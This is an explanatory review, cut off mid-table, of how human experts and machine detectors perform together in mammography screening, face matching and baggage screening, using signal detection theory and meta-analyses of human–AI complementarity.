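# How human-computer interaction causes failures in detection systems that pair a machine detector with an expert

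## The machine detector, the expert and the ways they are combined

In many searches for hidden or rare things, a machine examines each case and produces a verdict, a score or a mark on an image, and a trained person makes or confirms the final decision. Hospitals use this pairing to screen for breast cancer, and airports use it to check baggage X-rays. Face matching and the analysis of suspected deepfakes, which are videos or recordings forged with AI, also use it. The machine is the detector, the person is the expert, and the thing they are looking for, such as a tumour, a weapon or a forged video, is the target. The outcome that matters is joint performance, the accuracy of the decisions they make together. Joint performance can be better than either achieves alone, which researchers call complementarity. It can also fall between their separate results, or below both, and a test of the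 detector alone cannot show which of these will occur.

In one arrangement, a radiologist reads a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, that software has already marked. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied this in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, using a commercial system and Swedish screening images. The screen showed four views of the breasts, with a score from 0 to 100 underneath and a coloured patch over any spot that scored 10 or more. A score of 40 counted as positive. Three breast radiologists read the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within two years, first without the software and then, after a six-week break, with it.

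Suppose the woman has cancer. Radiologist and software may both find it, in which case the software has added little. Both may miss it, and she gets a letter saying that she is healthy. If the software marks a cancer that the radiologist would have passed over, the mark can rescue the decision, provided the radiologist believes it. And if the radiologist sees a cancer to which the software gives a low score, the score can only do harm. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues print an example of each kind of disagreement, and then a more awkward image: a cancer that their radiologists found unaided and missed with the software's help. Such losses were not rare. With the software on the screen, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed. (Some of that traffic would probably have happened anyway, since radiologists who read the same image twice do not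 always agree with themselves.)

The same four combinations apply to a healthy woman, except that the wrong verdict is a false alarm. The radiologists would have recalled 124 healthy women for further tests without the software, but only 53 with it.

### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

The radiologists in this experiment found fewer cancers but also recalled far fewer healthy women. Assessing whether they got better or worse usually starts with two rates. The hit rate is the share of real targets that the observer finds, and the false alarm rate is the share of target-free cases that the observer wrongly flags. Prevalence, the share of all cases that contain a target, is separate from both rates. It was 50% in the experiment and is around 0.5% in ordinary European screening.

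Neither rate measures skill on its own, because a radiologist who flags every mammogram has a hit rate of 100%. Engineers developed signal detection theory in the 1950s to address the same problem with radio receivers, and psychologists soon applied it to human observers. In 2000 Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock pointed out in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* that the theory can also be used to measure a human, a machine, or both working together on the same scale.

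The theory assumes that each case gives the observer some amount of evidence. Targets give more of it on average than non-targets do, but the two ranges overlap. The observer flags a case whenever the evidence exceeds a certain level, the criterion. Lowering the criterion brings in more hits and more false alarms at once. Only better discrimination, meaning less overlap between the two ranges, can raise the hit rate while the false alarm rate falls. The theory measures discrimination by d′ (pronounced "d prime") and the criterion by c:

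d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion to a point on the horizontal axis of a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one. The proportion is the share of the curve's area to the left of that point. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through an observer with a hit rate of 93.32% and a false alarm rate of 30.85%. The z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2.0 and c is −½ (1.5 − 0.5) = −0.5. A d′ of zero would mean that the observer cannot tell targets from non-targets at all. The negative c means that the observer leans towards "yes", whereas a positive c would mean a leaning towards "no".

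Applying the same arithmetic to the counts from the mammogram experiment gives the results below. Two readers examined each mammogram, which counts as flagged if either reader flagged it.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 84% | 33% | 1.42 | −0.28 |
| Radiologists with the software | 78% | 15% | 1.80 | +0.13 |
| Software alone | 69% | 4% | 2.25 | +0.63 |

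With the software, the radiologists discriminated better than before, but they also became less willing to report cancer, moving towards the software's stricter criterion. This shift accounts for the lost cancers. Even with the software's help, the radiologists discriminated less well on these images than the software alone. That comparison deserves some suspicion, because the radiologists had no earlier images or patient histories, and nobody had told them that half the women had cancer.

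The word "sensitivity" causes endless trouble here. In medicine it means the hit rate. In signal detection research it means discrimination, usually d′. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, writing for radiologists, report that the software decreased sensitivity, and in their sense it did, from 84% to 78%. A psychologist could look at the same table and report that sensitivity rose, from 1.42 to 1.80. (Medicine's "specificity" is less slippery: it is one minus the false alarm rate.)

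Both formulas also assume that the evidence for targets and for non-targets follows two bell curves of equal width. Researchers cannot check this from yes-or-no answers, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal widths particularly doubtful for some tasks. If experts rate their confidence instead, researchers can plot the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every possible criterion. The area under the resulting curve (AUC in medical papers) ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect performance. It equals the chance that the observer would pick the target when shown a target and a non-target side by side.

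### Who sees what, and when

In the Swedish experiment, the radiologists could see the software's marks while they examined the images. Hospitals can also combine software and experts in several other ways. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) gives the fullest list of these, based on a review of 13 studies covering about a million mammograms. In only two of those studies did the software do nothing except display marks and scores. Under that arrangement, the expert sees every case and only the expert decides. But the expert never forms an opinion independently of the marks, and nobody can work out afterwards what that opinion would have been.

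A department can avoid this by withholding the detector's verdict until the expert has reached a judgement. *A Narrative Review of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes using AI in this way, as a check after the radiologist's own interpretation. This procedure adds a step to every case. If the expert writes down the first opinion, it also leaves a record of what the expert thought unaided.

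In triage, the software sorts the cases before anyone looks at them. In the strict version, it closes the lowest-scoring cases as normal and no human reads them. Depending on the study, the software closed between 20% and 70% of mammograms this way. MASAI, a large Swedish trial, used a milder version in which two radiologists read each mammogram with the top score of 10 and one radiologist read each of the others.

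Many European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, so the detector can take the place of one of them. A second radiologist then usually settles the cases where the first radiologist and the detector disagree. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* covers a cautious variant, in which the detector's reading counts only when it matches the first radiologist's, and every other case goes to a second human reader, as it would have without the detector. Another variant has no arbiter and recalls the woman if either the radiologist or the detector flags her. In a German simulation that Sossavi and colleagues include, this rule produced a recall rate of up to 25.5%, against 13.4% for conventional double reading.

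Finally, in decision referral, the expert sees only the cases the detector is unsure about. The software clears cases with low scores, recalls those with high scores and passes the ones in between to the expert. In a Danish simulation, scores below 5 on a ten-point scale counted as normal, scores above 9.989 led directly to a recall, and two radiologists read the remaining cases.

The arrangement determines which of the detector's errors the expert has a chance to correct. Under strict triage or decision referral, no human sees a cancer with a low score, so a radiologist can neither catch it nor be influenced by the score to dismiss it. When the detector's marks are shown on the screen, the radiologist can in principle still find every cancer the software missed, but the low score may count against that finding. When the detector replaces one of two readers, it doesn't affect the other reader's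 first judgement. It can instead affect the arbiter, who may treat a disagreement between a reader and a machine differently from one between two readers.

### Too much trust, too little trust

Over-reliance means giving a detector's verdict more weight than its accuracy warrants, and under-use means giving it less. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call these misuse and disuse. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe misuse as acting on an aid's judgements uncritically and disuse as disregarding or underweighting them. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army, say that the same people often do both.

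Automation bias and complacency are more specific terms. An expert shows automation bias by accepting a verdict that the available evidence contradicts. An expert is complacent when they check less because they trust the detector, and so miss its errors. For example, a mammogram might show a slight distortion in the tissue but get a reassuring score of 3. One radiologist notices the distortion but dismisses it after seeing the score, which is automation bias. Another sees the score, glances over the image and never notices the distortion, which is complacency. Psychologists tend to explain complacency by where attention goes. Both radiologists send the woman home, so the two errors can't be distinguished by counting final decisions, but a remedy for one may not work for the other.

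The expert's errors also depend on whether the detector is silent or sounding an alarm. An expert who trusts the silence misses what the detector missed, and one who obeys every alarm acts on the false ones. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, a 2007 experiment by Wickens and Colcombe, calls trusting the silence "reliance" and acting on the alarm "compliance", terms it takes from the psychologist Joachim Meyer. One can rise while the other falls. For example, designers often set a detector to sound at the slightest evidence because they fear misses most, and its users then learn to disregard the alarms while trusting the silence more.

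The software in the mammogram experiment had the opposite setting and raised few alarms. The errors radiologists made by following it were nearly all misses. With the software, they dropped 168 of the flags they raised without it and added six new ones. Fifty-seven of the dropped flags were for women with cancer, and one of the added flags was a false alarm.

Those 57 readings do not establish over-reliance. The other 111 dropped flags belonged to healthy women, and the software alone distinguished cancer from non-cancer better than the radiologists did. An expert who gives a good detector exactly the weight it deserves will still sometimes follow it when it is wrong. To show over-reliance, we would have to compare how much the radiologists relied on the software with how accurate it was, and judge how harmful each kind of error is. A missed cancer is usually much worse than an unnecessary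 recall, so even two correct reversals for every wrong one may do more harm than good.

### An old subject with a new gap

Radiology had a version of this problem before it used software. In 1949 L. H. Garland, the president of the Radiological Society of North America, noted that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, radiologists found this disturbing and mysterious until researchers traced part of the disagreement to differences in the criteria they used.

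Wickens and Colcombe credit Pollack and Madans with the first study of human and machine as a team, in 1964. Pollack and Madans considered two simple ways to combine a person's verdict with a machine's: flag a case only if both flag it, or flag it if either does. Bartlett and McCarley report that people working with an automated aid discriminated less well than these rules predicted, although anyone could apply the rules without thinking.

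Two decades later, Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, considered factories, flight decks and power plant control rooms, where an operator has other work to do and looks closely only when an alarm goes off. They modelled the operator and alarm as a single detection system. Designers normally tuned the alarm to give the best hit and false alarm rates for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best one for the whole system, because the result also depends on how the operator monitors and how busy the operator is. Much of the later research elaborates on this point, which is still the strongest argument against judging a detector alone.

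In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley classified the ways people and automation fail together, and gave the field the terms misuse and disuse. They attributed disuse largely to false alarms, which become common when designers ignore how rare the target is. They also used the term abuse for the practice of designers and managers who automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the human operator.

Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, write that deepfake detection is "widely framed as a machine learning problem". They found relatively little systematic research on how well humans detect deepfakes, or on whether combining humans with machines would help. That may well be true of deepfakes, but the general problem has been studied for about sixty years. The 2026 study also leaves out how people react to a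 detector. It used a formula to combine the ratings of 200 people with the outputs of 95 detectors after the fact, so nobody had to decide whether to believe a detector.

Breast screening has far more data but much the same gap. Sossavi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies published up to January 2024, and nine of them were simulations on old records. These simulations pair a radiologist's decision from years ago with a score the software produces today. The radiologist never saw the score, so automation bias cannot occur. Of the other four studies, two were prospective and two compared real screening before and after the software was introduced.

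In the human factors experiments, a person sees the detector's verdict but is rarely an expert. Bartlett and McCarley's first experiment had 40 people recruited at an Australian university judge whether a pattern of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange. Wickens and Colcombe began with 12 student pilots. Such experiments are good for isolating a mechanism, but it is uncertain how far their results apply to a radiologist with ten years' practice. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues cite earlier work in which less experienced radiologists followed wrong AI suggestions more often.

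Researchers have studied the basic behaviour extensively, but have done much less work on trained experts using current detectors in their real jobs. In guidance for the European Society of Breast Imaging, published in *ESR Essentials*, Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the best way to bring AI into mammography screening is unknown, and call for close monitoring of whichever approach hospitals take. The guidance lets radiologists accept or overrule the software without explaining why in the report. That is reasonable as clinical practice, but a hospital that keeps no other record cannot find out when its radiologists overruled the software, or whether they were right to.

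## How well a detector and an expert could do together, and how well they do

The expert's unaided performance is a low standard for judging a pair, because the pair might outperform the expert and still do worse than the detector alone. Bartlett and McCarley used more demanding standards in their experiments with blue and orange dots. They calculated how well a person and a detector would do together under seven rules for combining the person's judgment with the detector's output, ranging from the best possible rule to a coin toss, and checked which rule came closest to what real people achieved.

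The participants were novices playing geologists who had to sort a fictional mineral called Vibranium into blue and orange strains. Each sample was a square of random blue and orange dots, with an average of 52% in the dominant colour. Before the sample appeared, the screen showed the detector's verdict and a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Aid judges: Orange 2.14". According to the instructions, the detector was right 93% of the time, a higher number meant it was more likely to be right, and participants were free to disagree with it. After each answer, they learned whether they had been correct.

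If orange counts as the target, participants in the first experiment had a hit rate of 0.82 and a false alarm rate of 0.14 when they worked alone, which gives a d′ of about 2.0. The experimenters set the detector's d′ at 3. They used two bell curves whose centres lay three standard deviations apart. For each sample, the program selected the curve that matched the correct answer and drew the detector's "evidence" from it at random, without examining the dots. The detector's mistakes were therefore unrelated to whatever made a sample hard for a person, which made conditions for teamwork unusually favourable.

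### Seven rules for combining two opinions

The best results come from pooling evidence instead of verdicts. Suppose that the person and the detector each have some amount of evidence about a case, measured on scales where the standard deviation is one. On average, targets then score higher than non-targets by d′₁ on the person's scale and by d′₂ on the detector's. Now add the two amounts together, giving them weights a₁ and a₂. In the sum, the gap between targets and non-targets is a₁d′₁ + a₂d′₂. If the two sets of errors are independent, the standard deviation of the sum is √(a₁² + a₂²). Joint d′ is the gap divided by the standard deviation, and it is largest when each party's weight is proportional to its own d′:

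d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

This is **optimal weighting**. In the dot experiment it gives √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6.

**Uniform weighting** gives both parties the same weight, however good each one is. The joint d′ is then (d′₁ + d′₂)/√2, or about 3.5 in the example. A person who averaged the two amounts of evidence would therefore do almost as well as one who weighted them optimally, so slightly wrong weights would explain little of a poor result.

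Both of these rules need a detector that reports the strength of its evidence as a number, and a person who can use that number. The remaining rules need only a yes-or-no answer.

Under the **contingent criterion** rule, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985, the person still examines the case but changes their own criterion to suit the detector's verdict. After a "yes" they demand less evidence before flagging, and after a "no" they demand more. Write H for a hit rate and F for a false alarm rate. The pair's rates are then:

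H = H(detector) × H(person after "yes") + [1 − H(detector)] × H(person after "no")

F = F(detector) × F(person after "yes") + [1 − F(detector)] × F(person after "no")

How far the person should move their criterion depends on the detector's predictive value, the probability that its verdict is correct at the actual prevalence. Let p be the probability of a target given the verdict. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the person should flag the case whenever their own evidence favours a target by a ratio of more than (1 − p)/p. With equal numbers of targets and non-targets and a detector that is right 93% of the time, that ratio is about 1 to 14 after a "yes" and 14 to 1 after a "no", so the person should overrule the detector only when their own evidence contradicts it by more than about 14 to 1.

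Someone who followed the rule perfectly would correct about 37% of the detector's errors and wrongly reverse about 1% of its correct answers. Accuracy would rise only from 93.3% to 94.9%, and d′ from 3.0 to about 3.3, because the detector's correct answers far outnumber its errors.

One of Pollack and Madans's two rules is much cruder and flags a case if either party flags it. The pair misses a target only when both miss it, so its hit rate is 1 − (1 − H₁)(1 − H₂). Its false alarm rate is likewise 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂). In the example, this gives 99% hits and 20% false alarms, for a d′ of about 3.1. Their other rule, which requires both to flag, has nearly the same d′ but is biased towards "no".

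**Deferring to the better party** gives that party's d′, here the detector's 3.0. The person has to know which party is better and never interfere with its decisions.

**Matching the detector's reliability** means following the detector in 93% of disagreements, because it is right 93% of the time, and trusting oneself in the rest. This is worse than always following the detector, because the person picks the exceptions without regard to who is more likely to be right. If R is the detector's reliability, the pair's hit rate is R × H(detector) + (1 − R) × H(person), the false alarm rate has the same form, and d′ is about 2.9. Psychologists have long known that people behave like this when they bet repeatedly on chance events.

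Finally, the person can settle every disagreement by a **coin flip**. The pair's hit rate and false alarm rate are then each halfway between the detector's and the person's, which lowers d′ to about 2.4.

### What the participants achieved

When participants in the first experiment could see the detector's verdict, they had a hit rate of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.10, for a d′ of about 2.6. The detector helped them, since their d′ without it was 2.0, but they still did worse than the detector alone. Counting both colours equally, they were right 84% of the time without help and 90% with it. The detector was right 93% of the time, and optimal weighting would have brought the pair to about 96%. Participants would have made a third fewer errors if they had ignored the dots and pressed whichever key the detector indicated.

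These figures are approximate because they are calculated from the group's average rates, which doesn't give the same result as averaging each person's d′. Bartlett and McCarley made the comparison person by person. In the first experiment, optimal weighting overestimated d′ by 1.06, uniform weighting by 0.97, the contingent criterion by 0.75, flagging if either party flags by 0.52, and deferring to the better party by 0.37. Matching the detector's reliability overestimated it by 0.16, which could be chance, and the coin flip underestimated it by 0.23. They then ran two more experiments with new volunteers and pooled the data from all three.

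| Rule | Predicted d′ in the worked example | Prediction minus observed d′, three experiments pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 3.6 | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | 3.5 | +0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | 3.3 | +0.69 |
| Flag if either party flags | 3.1 | +0.46 |
| Defer to the better party | 3.0 | +0.29 |
| Match the detector's reliability | 2.9 | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | 2.4 | −0.27 |

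The second experiment removed the number for the strength of the evidence and left only "blue" or "orange". The detector raised participants' d′ by 0.55, which was not detectably different from the 0.48 in the first experiment. The improvement should have shrunk if participants had been using the number. The third experiment restored the number, awarded five points for each correct answer and took away five for each mistake. The improvement was 0.58, also statistically indistinguishable from the first. So people seem to have ignored the most useful information the detector gave them, even though a crude rule such as following the detector when the number was high would have captured some of the benefit.

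The match with the reliability rule does not mean that participants used it. Someone using that rule would side with the detector in nearly every disagreement, and these participants did so far less often. When Bartlett and McCarley fitted four kinds of rule to the individual answers, two fitted about equally well. One was a contingent criterion with shifts that were too small. After a "yes" from the detector, the ideal criterion was c = −1.19 and the participants' was −0.54; after a "no", the ideal was +1.19 and theirs was +0.60. They shifted in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. On this account, they would have caught more of the detector's errors than an ideal user, but would also have overruled many more of its correct verdicts.

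The other good fit was a rule under which each person defers to the detector in a fixed share of disagreements. It fit only if we assume that this share varied almost evenly across people, from never to always. Bartlett and McCarley found it implausible that people would have no common tendency, and preferred the explanation based on small shifts in criterion. The difference matters in practice because a person who shifts their criterion will overrule the detector mostly when their own evidence is strong, while a person who defers at random is as likely to overrule it on an unclear case as on an obvious one.

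Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, tried to separate the two explanations by having people judge numerical readings at two levels of difficulty. A mixture fit the data best, in which people shift their criterion too little on some trials and simply defer to the detector on others. If so, a single remedy may not be enough, because encouraging people to rely more on the detector would help when they shift too little but not when they already defer to it.

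### When both make the same mistakes

The detector in the dot experiments made its errors at random. Real detectors usually analyze the same image as the expert, so a blurred photograph or dense breast tissue may cause both to make mistakes. A detector helps the expert less when it tends to be wrong on the same cases.

Signal detection theory can put a number on this. Let ρ be the correlation between the expert's evidence and the detector's among cases of the same kind. A positive ρ means, for example, that a forged video which looks unusually genuine to the detector tends to look unusually genuine to the expert too. The standard deviation of the weighted sum is now √(a₁² + a₂² + 2ρa₁a₂), and the best achievable d′ is given by:

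d′² = (d′₁² + d′₂² − 2ρd′₁d′₂) / (1 − ρ²)

With ρ at zero this reduces to optimal weighting. For a person with a d′ of 2 and a detector with a d′ of 3, the best possible result falls quickly as the correlation rises:

| Correlation ρ | Best possible joint d′ | Gain over the detector alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.25 | 3.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 3.06 | 0.06 |
| 2/3 | 3.00 | 0 |

At ρ = 2/3 the ideal weight on the person's evidence is zero. In general, the gain vanishes when ρ equals the weaker party's d′ divided by the stronger party's. Above that point the formula gives a gain again, but only because the ideal weight turns negative. The pair would have to treat the expert's suspicion as a reason not to flag the case, and it is hard to imagine a hospital adopting this. With plain averaging, the pair already does worse than the detector alone at ρ = 0.5, where its d′ is about 2.9.

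An expert and a detector that are about equally skilled can share many of their errors and still gain from working together, but if the detector is twice as good, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors is enough that the expert's opinion adds nothing, at least to average accuracy. An organisation that hopes its experts will improve on the detector therefore needs to know which cases each gets wrong, as well as how many.

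### Faces and suitcases

Face matching is a natural place to look for such a gain, because people still supervise automatic passport gates at airports on the theory that they will catch the machine's mistakes. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, tested this theory in five experiments. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person. They did the first half of the test alone. In the second half, most also saw "Computer says: same" or "Computer says: different", while a control group had no help.

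Carragher and Hancock recruited lay people online and paid them £2.50 each. They based the verdicts on those of a real face recognition system, which got all 168 pairs right. To have some errors to study, they reversed its verdict on a few pairs. In the first four experiments, these were the pairs on which the system had come closest to being wrong.

| Condition | Person alone, d′ | Person with system, d′ | System alone, d′ |
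|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% accurate system | 1.67 | 2.34 | 3.96 |
| 97.6%, with a similarity score | 1.63 | 2.52 | 3.96 |
| 92.9%, accuracy stated | 1.70 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| 92.9%, accuracy not stated | 1.55 | 2.08 | 2.93 |
| 54.8%, accuracy stated | 1.51 | 1.43 | 0.24 |
| 54.8%, accuracy not stated | 1.57 | 1.48 | 0.24 |
| 90.5%, wrong on easy pairs | 1.58 | 2.27 | 2.62 |
| 90.5%, wrong on hard pairs | 1.67 | 2.13 | 2.62 |

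In every condition with an accurate system, people improved but still did worse than the system alone. Adding a similarity score made no significant difference, just as the strength number had made none with the dots. Telling people how accurate the system was made no significant difference either. The system that was barely better than chance did not measurably worsen their performance, which suggests that they were not following it blindly.

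The system in the first row is far better than the one in the third, yet the people using it did hardly any better (2.34 against 2.28). The comparison is loose because these were different people in different experiments, but most of the extra accuracy seems to have been wasted. If people had simply followed the 97.6% system, their d′ would have risen from 1.67 to 3.96. Optimally weighting its judgments and their own would have added only about another 0.3, assuming independent errors.

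In the last experiment, the best test of human oversight, one version of the system made its errors on pairs that at least 89% of people got right without help. Participants who used this version were right on 83% of pairs, against 90.5% for the system alone. Carragher and Hancock had predicted that people would beat the system by correcting its obvious mistakes and following it elsewhere. But participants were less accurate on the obvious pairs when the system mislabelled them, and they overruled many of its correct verdicts on other pairs.

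The same researchers also compared the real system's similarity scores with the share of people who judged each pair correctly. For photographs of the same person, the correlation was 0.56, so people and the system tended to do worse on the same pairs. For photographs of different people, it was only −0.27 (negative because strangers who look alike are harder to tell apart). The ρ in the formula above, between the system and any one person, is probably weaker than these correlations, because using a large group averages out each person's inconsistency. Even so, with a d′ of 1.67 for the person and 3.96 for the system, a ρ of 0.42 would be enough to eliminate the possible gain.

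Shared errors cannot be the main explanation for these results, though. The dot detector's errors were independent of the participants' by design, and people could see the easy-pair errors by themselves, yet in both cases the pair did worse than the detector. Carragher and Hancock also point to earlier work on faces in which researchers collected human and machine judgements separately and took a weighted average, which did better than either alone. So the human judgements contained useful information, and the losses arose when people combined the judgements themselves.

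*Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) applies the same kind of comparison used for the dots to the data from all five experiments. Joint performance was closest to that predicted by the least efficient rules tested.

Performance seems slightly worse in baggage screening. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley, 2022) reports three experiments in which participants searched coloured X-ray images of luggage for a knife, with and without a detector that was right 93% of the time. Their results came closest to the coin flip, below what people had managed with the dots. Performance was similar regardless of when the detector's verdict appeared, how sure participants were of what they were looking for, and how common knives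 were.

Some evidence on faces suggests that trained experts would do no better. Carragher and Hancock report that passport officers in one study were on average no better than untrained people at matching unfamiliar faces, although individual officers ranged from 57% to 95% correct. In another study, participants saw the eight faces that a recognition system had picked from a large database as most similar to a given photograph, and had to say which, if any, showed the same person. Students were wrong more than half the time, and so were passport officers who used such systems in their daily work. Radiologists have a much larger advantage over laypeople, so these results may not carry over to medicine.

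The Swedish mammogram experiment allows a rough check with radiologists. Putting the hit and false alarm rates of the unaided radiologists and the software into the formulas above gives a d′ of about 2.7 for optimal weighting, 1.9 for matching the software's reliability and 1.6 for a coin flip. With the software's help, the radiologists reached 1.8, between the last two and in the same part of the scale as the volunteers with the dots. The figure of 2.7 is too high because the calculation treats the errors of radiologists and software as independent, which they surely are not. Still, the comparison gives little support to the idea that expertise alone solves the problem.

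### Better detectors, less efficient use

In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) tested people with detectors that were correct 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better detectors improved people's discrimination, but the 60% detector did not. Relative to the best possible result, people used the 60% detector almost perfectly and the two better ones very inefficiently.

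A habit of discounting the detector is sensible when the detector is weak but greatly reduces performance when it is strong. A detector that is right 60% of the time has a d′ of about 0.5. A person with a d′ of 2.0 loses almost nothing by ignoring it, because even optimal weighting would raise their d′ only to about 2.1. A detector that is right 96% of the time has a d′ of 3.5, and the same person could reach about 4.0 with its help.

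Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), in *Leaving money on the table*, also varied the difficulty of the task, assigning 127 participants to different combinations of difficulty and detector reliability. People fell furthest short of the ideal when the detector was most reliable and when the task was hardest. They should have relied on the detector most under these conditions, but they did not increase their reliance enough. Organisations are also most likely to buy a detector under these conditions.

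One result seems to contradict this, but it comes from a different measure of efficiency. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, asked university students to sort shapes into near-circles and near-ellipses, with help from a detector that was right either 82% or 50% of the time. In their first experiment, aided decisions were more efficient on the hard shapes than on the easy ones. They measured efficiency by comparing the speed of each student's responses with and without the detector, while the 127-person study compared accuracy with a theoretical optimum. Both findings may be true, because a detector can help people more on a hard task and still leave a larger share of its possible benefit unused.

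The advantage on hard shapes disappeared in a second experiment, where 36 new students worked with the good detector, the bad one and no detector, alternating at random. Before analysing the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues excluded four of its 36 students for scoring below 50% on hard shapes when the good detector was wrong. They took this as a sign that the students were not trying. They may be right, but students who trusted the detector completely would have produced the same pattern, and the experiment was partly meant to detect over-reliance.

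On average, then, people gave an accurate detector too little weight, even though they also accepted some verdicts that they would have rejected unaided.

### The average across many experiments

A few laboratories produced most of the work described so far, using similar methods. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) drew on a wider range of work, pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Many experiments had several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons in total. The paper put results from different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

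The combinations did considerably better than people alone (g = +0.64), but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The dot and face tasks showed the same pattern, and this result extends it to a large and mixed collection of tasks. Most published studies of AI assistance could report only the first, more favorable comparison because they never measured the AI alone.

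The average hides large differences. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a g of +0.46. When the AI was better, the combination lost to it, with a g of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
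|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The bird result shows that a person and an AI can do better together than either does alone, without any special procedure. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who were good at the task were also good at telling when the AI was wrong, whereas people who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had no basis for correcting it. If they are right, pairing will tend to go from improving performance to reducing it as detectors become better than the experts who supervise them.

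The kind of task mattered too. Decisions between fixed options, which include every detection task in this field, showed a loss of 0.27. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19, but there were only 34 comparisons and the gain could be due to chance. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, and they averaged a gain of 0.22, with far too little data to be sure of it.

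The figure of −0.23 may not apply to a particular hospital or airport, because results varied enormously between experiments and many participants were students or people doing small online jobs. Comparing the pair with whichever party scored higher alone is also slightly harsh, since that party may have scored higher partly by luck. Most experiments also counted all errors equally. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it may be worth keeping a person who lowers average accuracy but prevents a few disastrous mistakes. This is a reasonable defence of human oversight, but it requires evidence that the person does prevent such mistakes, and some participants let even obvious face matching errors through.

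A newer analysis of almost entirely different studies reached the same conclusion. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find, read and code the literature, and their October 2026 run covered 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = +0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons because the other studies had not measured the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, but those studies may also have differed in other ways.

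This newer evidence is less relevant to detection than its size suggests. It covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. It excludes experiments with simple classifiers or rule-based aids, so a study in which a conventional program flags suspicious luggage would not qualify. The researchers checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the coding may be wrong. The findings are still evidence that several years of progress in AI have not eliminated the shortfall.

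Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that these averages are too pessimistic. In the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis, they found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Participants therefore had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only ten of the papers included conditions with feedback. When the AI explained its answers and participants also received feedback, the two together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (g = +0.30). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better one alone (g = −0.31).

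The positive figure comes from 24 comparisons, and its margin of error includes zero. No experiment in the set varied feedback while holding everything else constant. Feedback alone does not seem to be enough. Bartlett and McCarley told their participants the right answer after each of 50 practice trials and 100 real ones with the detector, and the participants still did worse than the detector. However, they had no explanations, and the dots offered few clues to when the detector might be wrong. Berger and colleagues accept that feedback helps less when it is noisy or late. That is a serious limitation for breast screening, where a radiologist who overrules the software and sends a woman home may not find out for a year or two whether it was a mistake.

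## Why experts ignore good advice from a detector and follow bad advice

The experiments with dots and faces found that people give an accurate detector too little weight. Reader studies, in which experts judge a set of cases whose true answers are known, often seem to find the opposite. When researchers slip wrong verdicts into the set, experts accept many of them, and the researchers report automation bias. The same habit in the same person can produce both results, so the difference doesn't have to mean that one group of researchers made a mistake or that radiologists behave differently from students.

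Suppose that a detector is right in 93% of cases and an expert working alone is right in 84%, as in the dot experiment, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the expert yields half the time, regardless of who is right. Over 10,000 cases, this happens:

| Before the expert sees the verdict | Cases | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
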